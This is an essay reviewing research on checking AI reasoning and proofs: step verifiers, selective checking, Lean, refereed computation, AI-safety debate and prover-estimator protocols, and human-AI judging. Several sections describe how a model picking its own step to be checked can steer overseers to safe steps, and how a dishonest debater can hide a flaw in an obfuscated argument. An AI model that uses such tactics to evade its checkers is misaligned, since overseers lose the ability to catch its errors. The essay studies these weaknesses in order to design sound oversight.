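*OPV* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) shortens the reasoning before checking it. A model first summarizes a long chain of thought, keeping the steps that contribute to the answer and dropping false starts and repeated calculations. A verifier with 32 billion parameters then checks the summary and identifies the first error. Experts can also label these summaries much faster than full chains, and the team collected more than 40,000 labeled solutions for training.

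On the paper's own test set, without access to the correct answers, the verifier scored an F1 of 83.1 for deciding whether a solution contained any error, compared with 76.3 for the much larger Qwen3-Max-Preview. For naming the exact step, the verifier scored 74.7 and Qwen3-Max-Preview 67.3. On ProcessBench, Qwen3-Max-Preview was slightly better at naming the step. Both models read the same solutions, so these results reflect the training, not the value of summarizing. Measuring that would require testing the same verifier on both full chains and summaries of the same reasoning.

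A summary can also create errors or hide them. Wu and colleagues ran the verifier over 674,000 worked solutions whose final answers had passed a check, and it flagged 53,700. Experts agreed with 44 of the 50 flags they examined. Two of the six false alarms came from gaps in the summary that were not in the original reasoning. It would be more worrying if the summarizer repaired a false step, because the verifier would then miss the error. The summary also keeps the steps that the written argument needs, which may not be the ones that led to the model's answer.

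### Judging attempts by their openings

The first step takes no skill to choose, and Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* that it deserves attention. They divided chains of thought wherever the model wrote "Alternatively" and had the model answer from the first part alone. When that answer was wrong, the full chain's accuracy was about 40% lower on average. In a second test, they started one model off with a worked solution whose result they had changed by 1 or 10. The model reached the right answer 28.5% of the time, compared with 94.8% when they left the result unchanged.

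In one experiment, a model wrote the first 512 tokens of 64 attempts at a problem. A process reward model scored these openings, and the first model finished only the best 16 to save computation. A majority vote among those 16 was about as accurate as a vote among all 64, and this method used less than 30% of the tokens on average. For the largest of the four models tested, accuracy was 70.1% with 16 attempts and 70.2% with all 64.

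Nearly all of that saving comes from finishing only a quarter of the attempts. The headline result compares the 16 attempts with the best-scoring openings to all 64, but showing that the scores help would require comparing them to 16 chosen at random, which would save slightly more. The method also sorts attempts, so it can discard one with a bad opening. Someone with a single argument to check has no other attempt to use instead, and the decisive error in that argument may well come after the opening.

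### Solving for longer instead

Tokens spent on checking could also go into a better first attempt. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (Dip, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compares these two uses of tokens for whole answers. The small model Qwen3-4B answered 500 MATH problems with a limit of 4,096 tokens. A second program, SEVRA, then selected which answers the model should check and, if necessary, repair.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens used per problem | Correct answers made wrong |
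|---|---|---|---|
| Short attempt, no check | 59.0% | 4,313 | 0% |
| Short attempt, check every answer | 75.5% | 8,125 | 2.2% |
| Short attempt, check selected answers | 76.3% | 7,104 | 1.0% |
| Attempt with an 8,192-token limit, no check | 76.0% | 5,124 | 0% |

Checking only selected answers did half as much damage to correct ones as checking every answer. It was also more accurate overall, but that difference could be due to chance. Doubling the length limit on the first attempt did as well as selective checking and used 28% fewer tokens. On grade-school problems, both methods scored 94.5%, and the longer attempt used slightly fewer tokens. On questions about everyday knowledge, checking every answer lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 72.3%.

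This counts against adding a checking stage by default, but less than it seems to. Many of the short attempts failed because they hit the limit, so checking them largely meant completing them. Among the grade-school problems, 38 attempts were cut off, and checking raised their accuracy from 16% to 53%. Checking all of the other 1,281 lowered their accuracy from 95.7% to 94.6%. A simple rule based on signs such as whether the attempt had been cut off chose almost as well as a trained model. Dip and colleagues recommend setting the first budget properly, then adding selective checks where an application needs explicit verification or has to avoid spoiling correct answers. When someone else has already finished an argument, giving its author more time is not an option.

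### Reading the whole proof five times

Some of the strongest results from 2025 came from checking everything repeatedly. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025), a model writes a proof, reviews it step by step, and revises it in response to the review. This loop solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with each of three models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5). When the same models wrote 32 solutions to each problem and chose the best themselves, they scored 21% to 38%. The loop ran as many times as necessary, so the two methods were not given the same amount of compute.

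The review is less uniform than it sounds because it handles two kinds of problem differently. A critical error is a false statement or a logical fallacy. After finding one, the reviewer skips every step that relies on it but still checks the independent parts, such as the other cases of a proof by cases. A justification gap is a step that may well be true but lacks a sufficient argument. The reviewer assumes such a step is true and continues. The reviewer therefore follows the dependencies between steps, and the author learns whether a step needs replacing or only a better argument.

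The loop accepts a proof only if it passes five reviews. If each review misses a given error half the time, and the misses are independent, all five miss it only about 3% of the time. More reviews also produce more false alarms, but a false alarm doesn't permanently reject the proof. The model can remove a mistaken objection from the report, or rewrite the passage more clearly and submit it again. Checking every step is much more attractive when a false alarm leads only to another round.

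Huang and Yang report from experience that the reviewer seldom misses critical errors and sometimes objects to gaps that no mathematician would mind, but they did not measure its accuracy. Their result shows that repeated full checks can work. They did not try reviewing only the most doubtful part of each proof, so it is unknown whether fewer checks would have been enough.

### The experiment that would settle it

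None of these studies compares checking only the weakest step of a finished argument with checking every step, using the same verifier and the same budget. Together, they support a quick check of every step followed by more intensive checks of a few. SWE-Verifier, the Sudoku policy and PRO all work this way, with PRO examining a step closely only when it conflicts with the next. A first pass of some kind is hard to avoid, since a verifier can't identify the weakest step without reading the others.

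A direct test would need solutions with known decisive errors, which researchers could confirm by correcting each one and seeing whether the answer comes right. It would also need an equal number of sound solutions. For each solution, the same verifier would get the same number of tokens, including those it uses to choose a step, and would spend them in one of these ways:

- equally on all steps
- on the step that it considers most likely to overturn the conclusion
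- on its top three choices
- on a step chosen at random
- on the step known to contain the decisive error (in sound solutions, a random step)
- on several readings of the whole solution
- on solving the problem again and comparing answers.

Checking a random step would show how much of the benefit comes from thoroughness alone. Checking the known step would show the most that perfect naming could achieve. Together, the two results would replace the invented 0.95 in the break-even calculation with a measured figure. The last option, solving the problem twice, matters because checking may work less well than that, and it nearly lost to longer first attempts.

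The researchers would report how many errors each method found and how many sound solutions it rejected. With 1,000 flawed solutions, a difference of five percentage points in errors found would be too large to be due to chance. They should also repeat the test at several token budgets, since AGPV lost to Self-Refine at 40,000 tokens and beat it at 90,000. Targeting will probably do best at medium budgets, because the verifier needs enough tokens to choose well, but with plenty it can check every step properly.

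### When checking every step is cheap

The break-even calculation assumes that effort is scarce, which is hardly true of checking a proof written in Lean. A program checks every step and accepts it only if it follows from the definitions, the axioms and what has already been proved. The program is practically certain to catch an invalid step, and running it takes little effort compared with writing the proof. Checking one chosen step can therefore at best tie with checking them all, even if the choice is always right. False alarms don't accumulate either. Lean will reject a true statement if its proof leaves something out, but it won't reject a complete proof by chance, however many steps it has.

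Most of the effort goes into writing the argument in Lean. Huang and Yang acknowledge that a proof accepted by Lean is certain to be sound, but they worked in ordinary language because formal proofs are long, cumbersome and unreadable for most mathematicians. OpenAI's October results include many complete Lean proofs, which suggests that writing them has since become much easier to automate. Outside mathematics and software, few arguments have been written in a form a program could check.

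Formal checking also doesn't test the premises. Lean could confirm that if Anna's train arrives at 9:20 and her walk takes fifteen minutes, she will reach the office at 9:35, before her 10:00 interview, but it couldn't find out when the train arrives. In a mathematical proof, the corresponding weak points are the definitions and the statement of the theorem, which may not match what their author intended. These are usually a small part of the text, so a person can read them closely. The physicists who reviewed OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof began with these parts, where they found that the theorem was slightly too weak.

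## What if the wrong step is named, or no single step stands out?

Targeted verification needs someone to choose the step, and the simplest option is to let the model that wrote the argument choose. But an author who wants approval can pick a step that is sure to pass. Suppose Anna wants her travel plan approved, and the person approving it will check one step that she picks. Her best choice is the interview's starting time, because the invitation confirms it. The plan is then approved without anyone looking up the train. In the break-even calculation, checking a step chosen this way does worse than checking one picked at random.

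### Naming a safe step

Training could give a model the same incentive. Suppose it gets 1 point if the step it names passes a check and nothing if the step fails. Naming a step with a 20% chance of being wrong earns 0.80 points on average, and naming one with a 1% chance earns 0.99. Reinforcement learning would push the model toward naming steps that are unlikely to be wrong, even if it had no plan to deceive anyone.

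None of the training studies described so far rewarded a model in this way, so it is unclear how quickly the habit would form. People do something similar. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, ran debates between people and found that a debater defending a false answer could avoid precise replies and steer the discussion away from the weak parts of the argument.

One remedy is to check some of the unnamed steps at random and charge a larger penalty for errors there. Take an argument with nine safe steps and one that has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the model names the doubtful step, it loses 1 point whenever that step fails, or 0.2 points on average. If it names a safe step, an audit of one of the other nine finds the doubtful step only one time in nine. Honest naming therefore pays only if the penalty is above 9 points. In general,

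penalty > number of unnamed steps / number of steps audited.

If only one step of a 100-step argument is audited, the penalty for a wrong step must be more than 99 points, and a model that didn't know the step was wrong would receive the same penalty. A model could also make the audit less likely to land on a wrong step by padding its argument with harmless ones.

Rewarding the model when the step it names turns out to be wrong removes the incentive to hide errors, but it creates an incentive to insert an obvious error and name it. The reward for a correct conclusion therefore has to stay well above the reward for naming a faulty step, as it did for DeepSeekMath-V2.

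A gentler method asks the model how likely each step is to be wrong, then audits one step at random. The penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the step is wrong, 0 if it is right). For a step with a 20% chance of being wrong, the average penalty is 0.160 if the model says 20% and 0.196 if it says 1%. Stating the true probability always gives the lowest average penalty, however long the argument is. The incentive is weak, though, because an audit seldom reaches any particular step, and the method can only reveal doubts that the model has.

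A second model could choose the step instead. Probes trained on one model's activations were able to pick out the important steps in another model's reasoning, so this would lose little information. But the second model needs an incentive to look hard and not to invent flaws. A contest can provide both incentives if an opponent gains by finding an error and a referee checks the disputed step.

### Letting a disagreement choose

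Refereed computation is the simplest contest of this kind. A client with a weak computer asks several parties to run the same long calculation and, if their answers differ, decides which to accept. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum showed in *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) that the client can determine the correct answer as long as at least one party is honest.

Suppose two parties report different results for a calculation of 1,024 steps.

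1. The referee asks both for the state of the calculation (everything in its memory) after step 512.
2. If the two states match, the referee turns to the second half. If they differ, the referee turns to the first half.
3. The referee keeps halving. After ten questions, one step is left, which both parties start from the same state and finish in different ones.
4. The referee carries out that step and rejects any party whose result is wrong.

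Searching a calculation of a million steps takes only 20 questions. The parties can check whether two states match by sending only a hash of each, which is a short code computed from the state. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) describes a version for many parties, in which each such search eliminates at least one of them.

The search always ends at a step on which the parties differ, so nobody has to judge which step looks doubtful, and a dishonest party can't steer the referee to a safe one. This works only under strict conditions, including that at least one party does the work honestly. If both give the same wrong answer, there is no dispute and the referee checks nothing. *Outsourcing Computation* (2019) tries to rely on two self-interested parties instead, using an idea from the prisoner's dilemma. Each commits to its result privately, and the referee questions them only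 if the results differ.

The steps also have to be deterministic, so that honest parties starting from the same state always get identical results. AI computations often aren't, since the same program can give slightly different numbers on different hardware. *Verde* (2025) applies refereed computation to language models by narrowing a dispute to a single step of training or inference, then to a single operation within it. Its developers had to write versions of the common operations that give exactly the same results on different machines. The whole procedure takes at least two but less than ten times as much computation as running the program once.

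Verde could confirm that a particular model produced a chain of thought, but this would not show that the reasoning in it is sound. Prose has no agreed "state after step 512" for two parties to compare.

### Debate between models

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a contest between two models in which one's win is the other's loss. Each model answers a question, and then the two take turns making short statements. A person decides which model gave the most true and useful information.

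"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked where someone should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge then has to settle only the point about the passport, without comparing beaches or temperatures. Together the debaters have chosen which step the judge checks, because each was trying to reach a point it would win.

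A debate can also find an error by repeatedly halving the range where it could be. Suppose Alice claims there are 173 prime numbers up to 1,024, when there are 172. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and at least one of those counts must be wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, and she splits that half again. After ten rounds, they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Unlike the referee, who finds which half to search by comparing two records, Bob has to work out for himself which half contains an error.

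The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues said this had to be tested in each setting. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that a judge would need very few checks, with the number growing only logarithmically. But the proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and it does not show whether debates between real models would need so few checks.

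In Irving and colleagues' own experiment, two agents debated which handwritten digit an image showed. They argued by revealing single pixels to a classifier that saw nothing else. With six pixels, the classifier was right 88.9% of the time, up from 59.4% without the debate. Opponents can therefore direct a judge's attention well, at least when they can only point to evidence and cannot misstate it.

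Results with language models are mixed. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, compared debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer without an opponent. On code, logic and math, debate helped weaker AI judges more than consultancy did if the judge was above a certain level of ability. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found the benefit only for human judges. The two results are compatible if the second paper's AI judges were below that level.

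### When nobody can find the flaw

Barnes and Christiano found a more serious problem, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. In their experiments, people debated physics questions, and a dishonest debater could often build an argument that contained a fatal error, with no clue to where the error was.

Factoring is one example. A quick test can show that a 617-digit product of two large primes isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater says that the number is prime, divides the possible smaller factors into 1,024 ranges, and claims for each range that it contains no factor. Both debaters know that exactly one of these claims is false, but neither knows which one, so the honest debater can't tell the judge where to look. Each range is also far too large to search, so the same problem occurs when the debaters split one further.

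Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate in practice, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments that depend on factoring. They were more worried about the physics arguments and described a general way to construct them. The dishonest debater picks a substantial claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater assumes the claim is true, uses it to support the answer, and repeats this with other claims. No claim looks suspicious, even to the debater, who doesn't know which ones are false. They saw no way to find the flaw in such an argument except to read every statement.

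The honest arguments looked much the same, since they were also long and an error in any one of many statements could undermine them. To side with the honest debater on a single statement, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of it, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

They also considered whether an obfuscated argument could be detected because it isn't the debater's reason for believing the conclusion. But that is often true of honest experts' arguments too. An expert may know the answer from long experience and then have to construct a different argument that a layperson can follow.

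An obfuscated argument has a wrong step, but ranking the steps by doubt would not put it first. If one of 1,024 similar-looking steps is wrong, checking one at random finds it about 0.1% of the time, and an even chance of finding it takes 512 checks. Barnes and Christiano concluded that this kind of debate can establish an argument only if it is short enough to search or so robust that it fails only when many steps are wrong. They added that anyone able to check enough steps to find the error might as well have both debaters write out their full arguments and run a checker over everything. This supports checking every step equally when an argument is long and fragile.

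### Putting a probability on every claim

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the two models different jobs, so the opponent no longer has to find the flaw.

1. The prover breaks its claim into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator states how likely each subclaim is to be true.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimator's figure is too high or too low.
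4. The prover breaks that subclaim down in the same way, and the process repeats until a person can judge the subclaim that is left.

In the last round, the prover earns

reward = direction × (judge's verdict − estimator's probability)

where the direction is +1 for "too low" and −1 for "too high", and the verdict is 1 for true and 0 for false. Earlier rounds work similarly, but compare the estimator's figure for a claim with its figures for that claim's parts.

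Suppose the dishonest debater in the factoring example repeatedly splits the range into four, producing 1,024 small ranges after five rounds. The estimator can't identify the false subclaim, so in the first round it gives each of the four a 1/4 chance of being false. The subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by 1/4. The error falls to 1/16 in the second round and about 0.001 by the fifth. Giving the subclaims equal probabilities keeps the estimator's error small, and the prover can gain very little because it can't locate the flaw either.

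The disadvantage is that an estimator can use the same tactic against a correct argument with many steps, since small doubts about each one add up. The protocol therefore works only for arguments that are stable:

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × (largest chance that any one subclaim changes)

Redundant support makes an argument more stable by lowering ρ. When ρ is low, small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and 66 do. At least 17 of those would have to be wrong to overturn it. If the errors are spread evenly, each of the 66 has a 17/66 chance of being among them, so ρ is about 4. If only 50 papers support the claim, one wrong paper is enough to overturn it, and ρ is 50. For an argument that needs all of its 1,024 steps, ρ is 1,024.

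Stability is the most restrictive assumption, but the proof needs others. An honest prover must be able to answer every subclaim it puts forward. Training must reach an equilibrium in which the estimator responds about as well as possible to the prover's strategy. The prover can make only a few subclaims at a time, because each one multiplies the estimator's work by eight. The guarantee holds only on average over many questions. If there is no stable argument for a claim, the protocol rejects it even when it is true, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard as the safe way to fail.

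The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. A July 2026 revision corrects this. It also suggests that debaters prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use prover–estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

### Sample one claim or reject the argument

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The opponent can either show that the argument is too fragile, in which case its author loses at once, or pick a subclaim at random for the next round.

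If the author says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, but most of the 99 don't, then at least 17 of the 66 must be misreported or mistaken. A random pick from the 66 finds a false subclaim at least a quarter of the time. If the author relies on only 50 of the 99 papers, the opponent might have to check all 50 to find one bad paper. The opponent then objects that the argument is too fragile, and the author has to find a better one.

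Suppose each paper rests on 99 further subclaims, and each of those on 99 more. The lowest level then has 970,299 subclaims. If ρ is no more than 4 in each round, an opponent that picks at random in each of three rounds still has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a lie. Repeating the debate a few hundred times makes exposure almost certain. This guarantee holds for every question, not only on average. Honesty is also each side's best strategy, whatever the other does.

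Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if the only way to learn about human judgments is to ask for them one at a time. However, a verifier can often tell from the wording that a step is doubtful, so the proof doesn't rule out better ways of naming the weakest step in a fragile argument. The limit still applies to arguments whose wording gives no such signs.

### A failed attempt with small models

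*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) tested prover–estimator debate with Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, on questions about long reading passages. Larger models judged the final subclaims in place of people.

Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's rewards were mostly negative. The debates were also poor. In a sample from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator put every probability near 50%.

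Guan and Hou describe this as a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what training can teach, and say that the cause isn't just a lack of scale. The claim about scale is hard to establish with models this small. In the main experiment, training ran for at most 100 rounds and updated the prover every fifth round, or about 20 times. The estimator learned from the larger models' verdicts instead of playing the game that the theory describes, and the experiment included no obfuscated arguments. Guan and Hou say that the experiment doesn't refute the protocol, but nobody seems to have shown yet that the protocol works with real models.

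### People as checkers

In most of these proposals, a person makes the final judgment, but the AI's help may change it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found this effect in 35,613 judgments from 416 people. The 3,957 questions included whether an AI was lying and whether a plan for a household robot was unsafe. At least three people answered each question in each condition, and the study used their most common answer.

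One group worked alone. A second group saw up to three possible answers from Anthropic's Sonnet, in random order, with a short reason for each. A third group used a system in which Google's Gemini split the question into smaller tasks, answered the ones it was confident about, and left the rest to the person.

People with help repeated more of the models' mistakes. On questions that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, people were right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% of the time when they saw the possible answers. On questions that Gemini got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with the divided tasks. On questions that the models got right, help raised people's accuracy by 7.3 and 11.5 percentage points. Overall accuracy therefore hardly changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% and 64.5% with it.

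These figures don't quite measure how often people detect errors, because nobody asked the participants to find a mistake in a particular answer. The researchers also ran the conditions as separate studies and can't show that they assigned people at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of the drop. Other results suggest that the help itself was partly responsible. In two of the eight sets of questions, the researchers looked at cases where Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another answer on the list was right. People who chose from the list picked the right answer only 11% of the time in one set and 16% in the other, while choosing at random would have succeeded at least a third of the time.

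Of everything in the study, the divided tasks come closest to directing people's attention, since Gemini was supposed to leave them the parts it was unsure about. On a set of questions about different cultures, it filled in 96% of the tasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left the person nothing to answer. If the model is confident and wrong, its mistake is among the answers it already filled in, so it directs people to the wrong place even without any incentive to mislead them.

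The study didn't test whether it helps to mark one step of an argument and ask a person to check it. Marking a step need not reveal the AI's verdict on it. That may matter, because in earlier fact-checking work cited by Shi and colleagues, people relied on AI more sensibly when they saw the evidence it had found but not its verdict. A direct test would randomly assign people to read the same flawed arguments with the decisive step marked, a harmless step marked, or nothing marked, and count the errors each group found.
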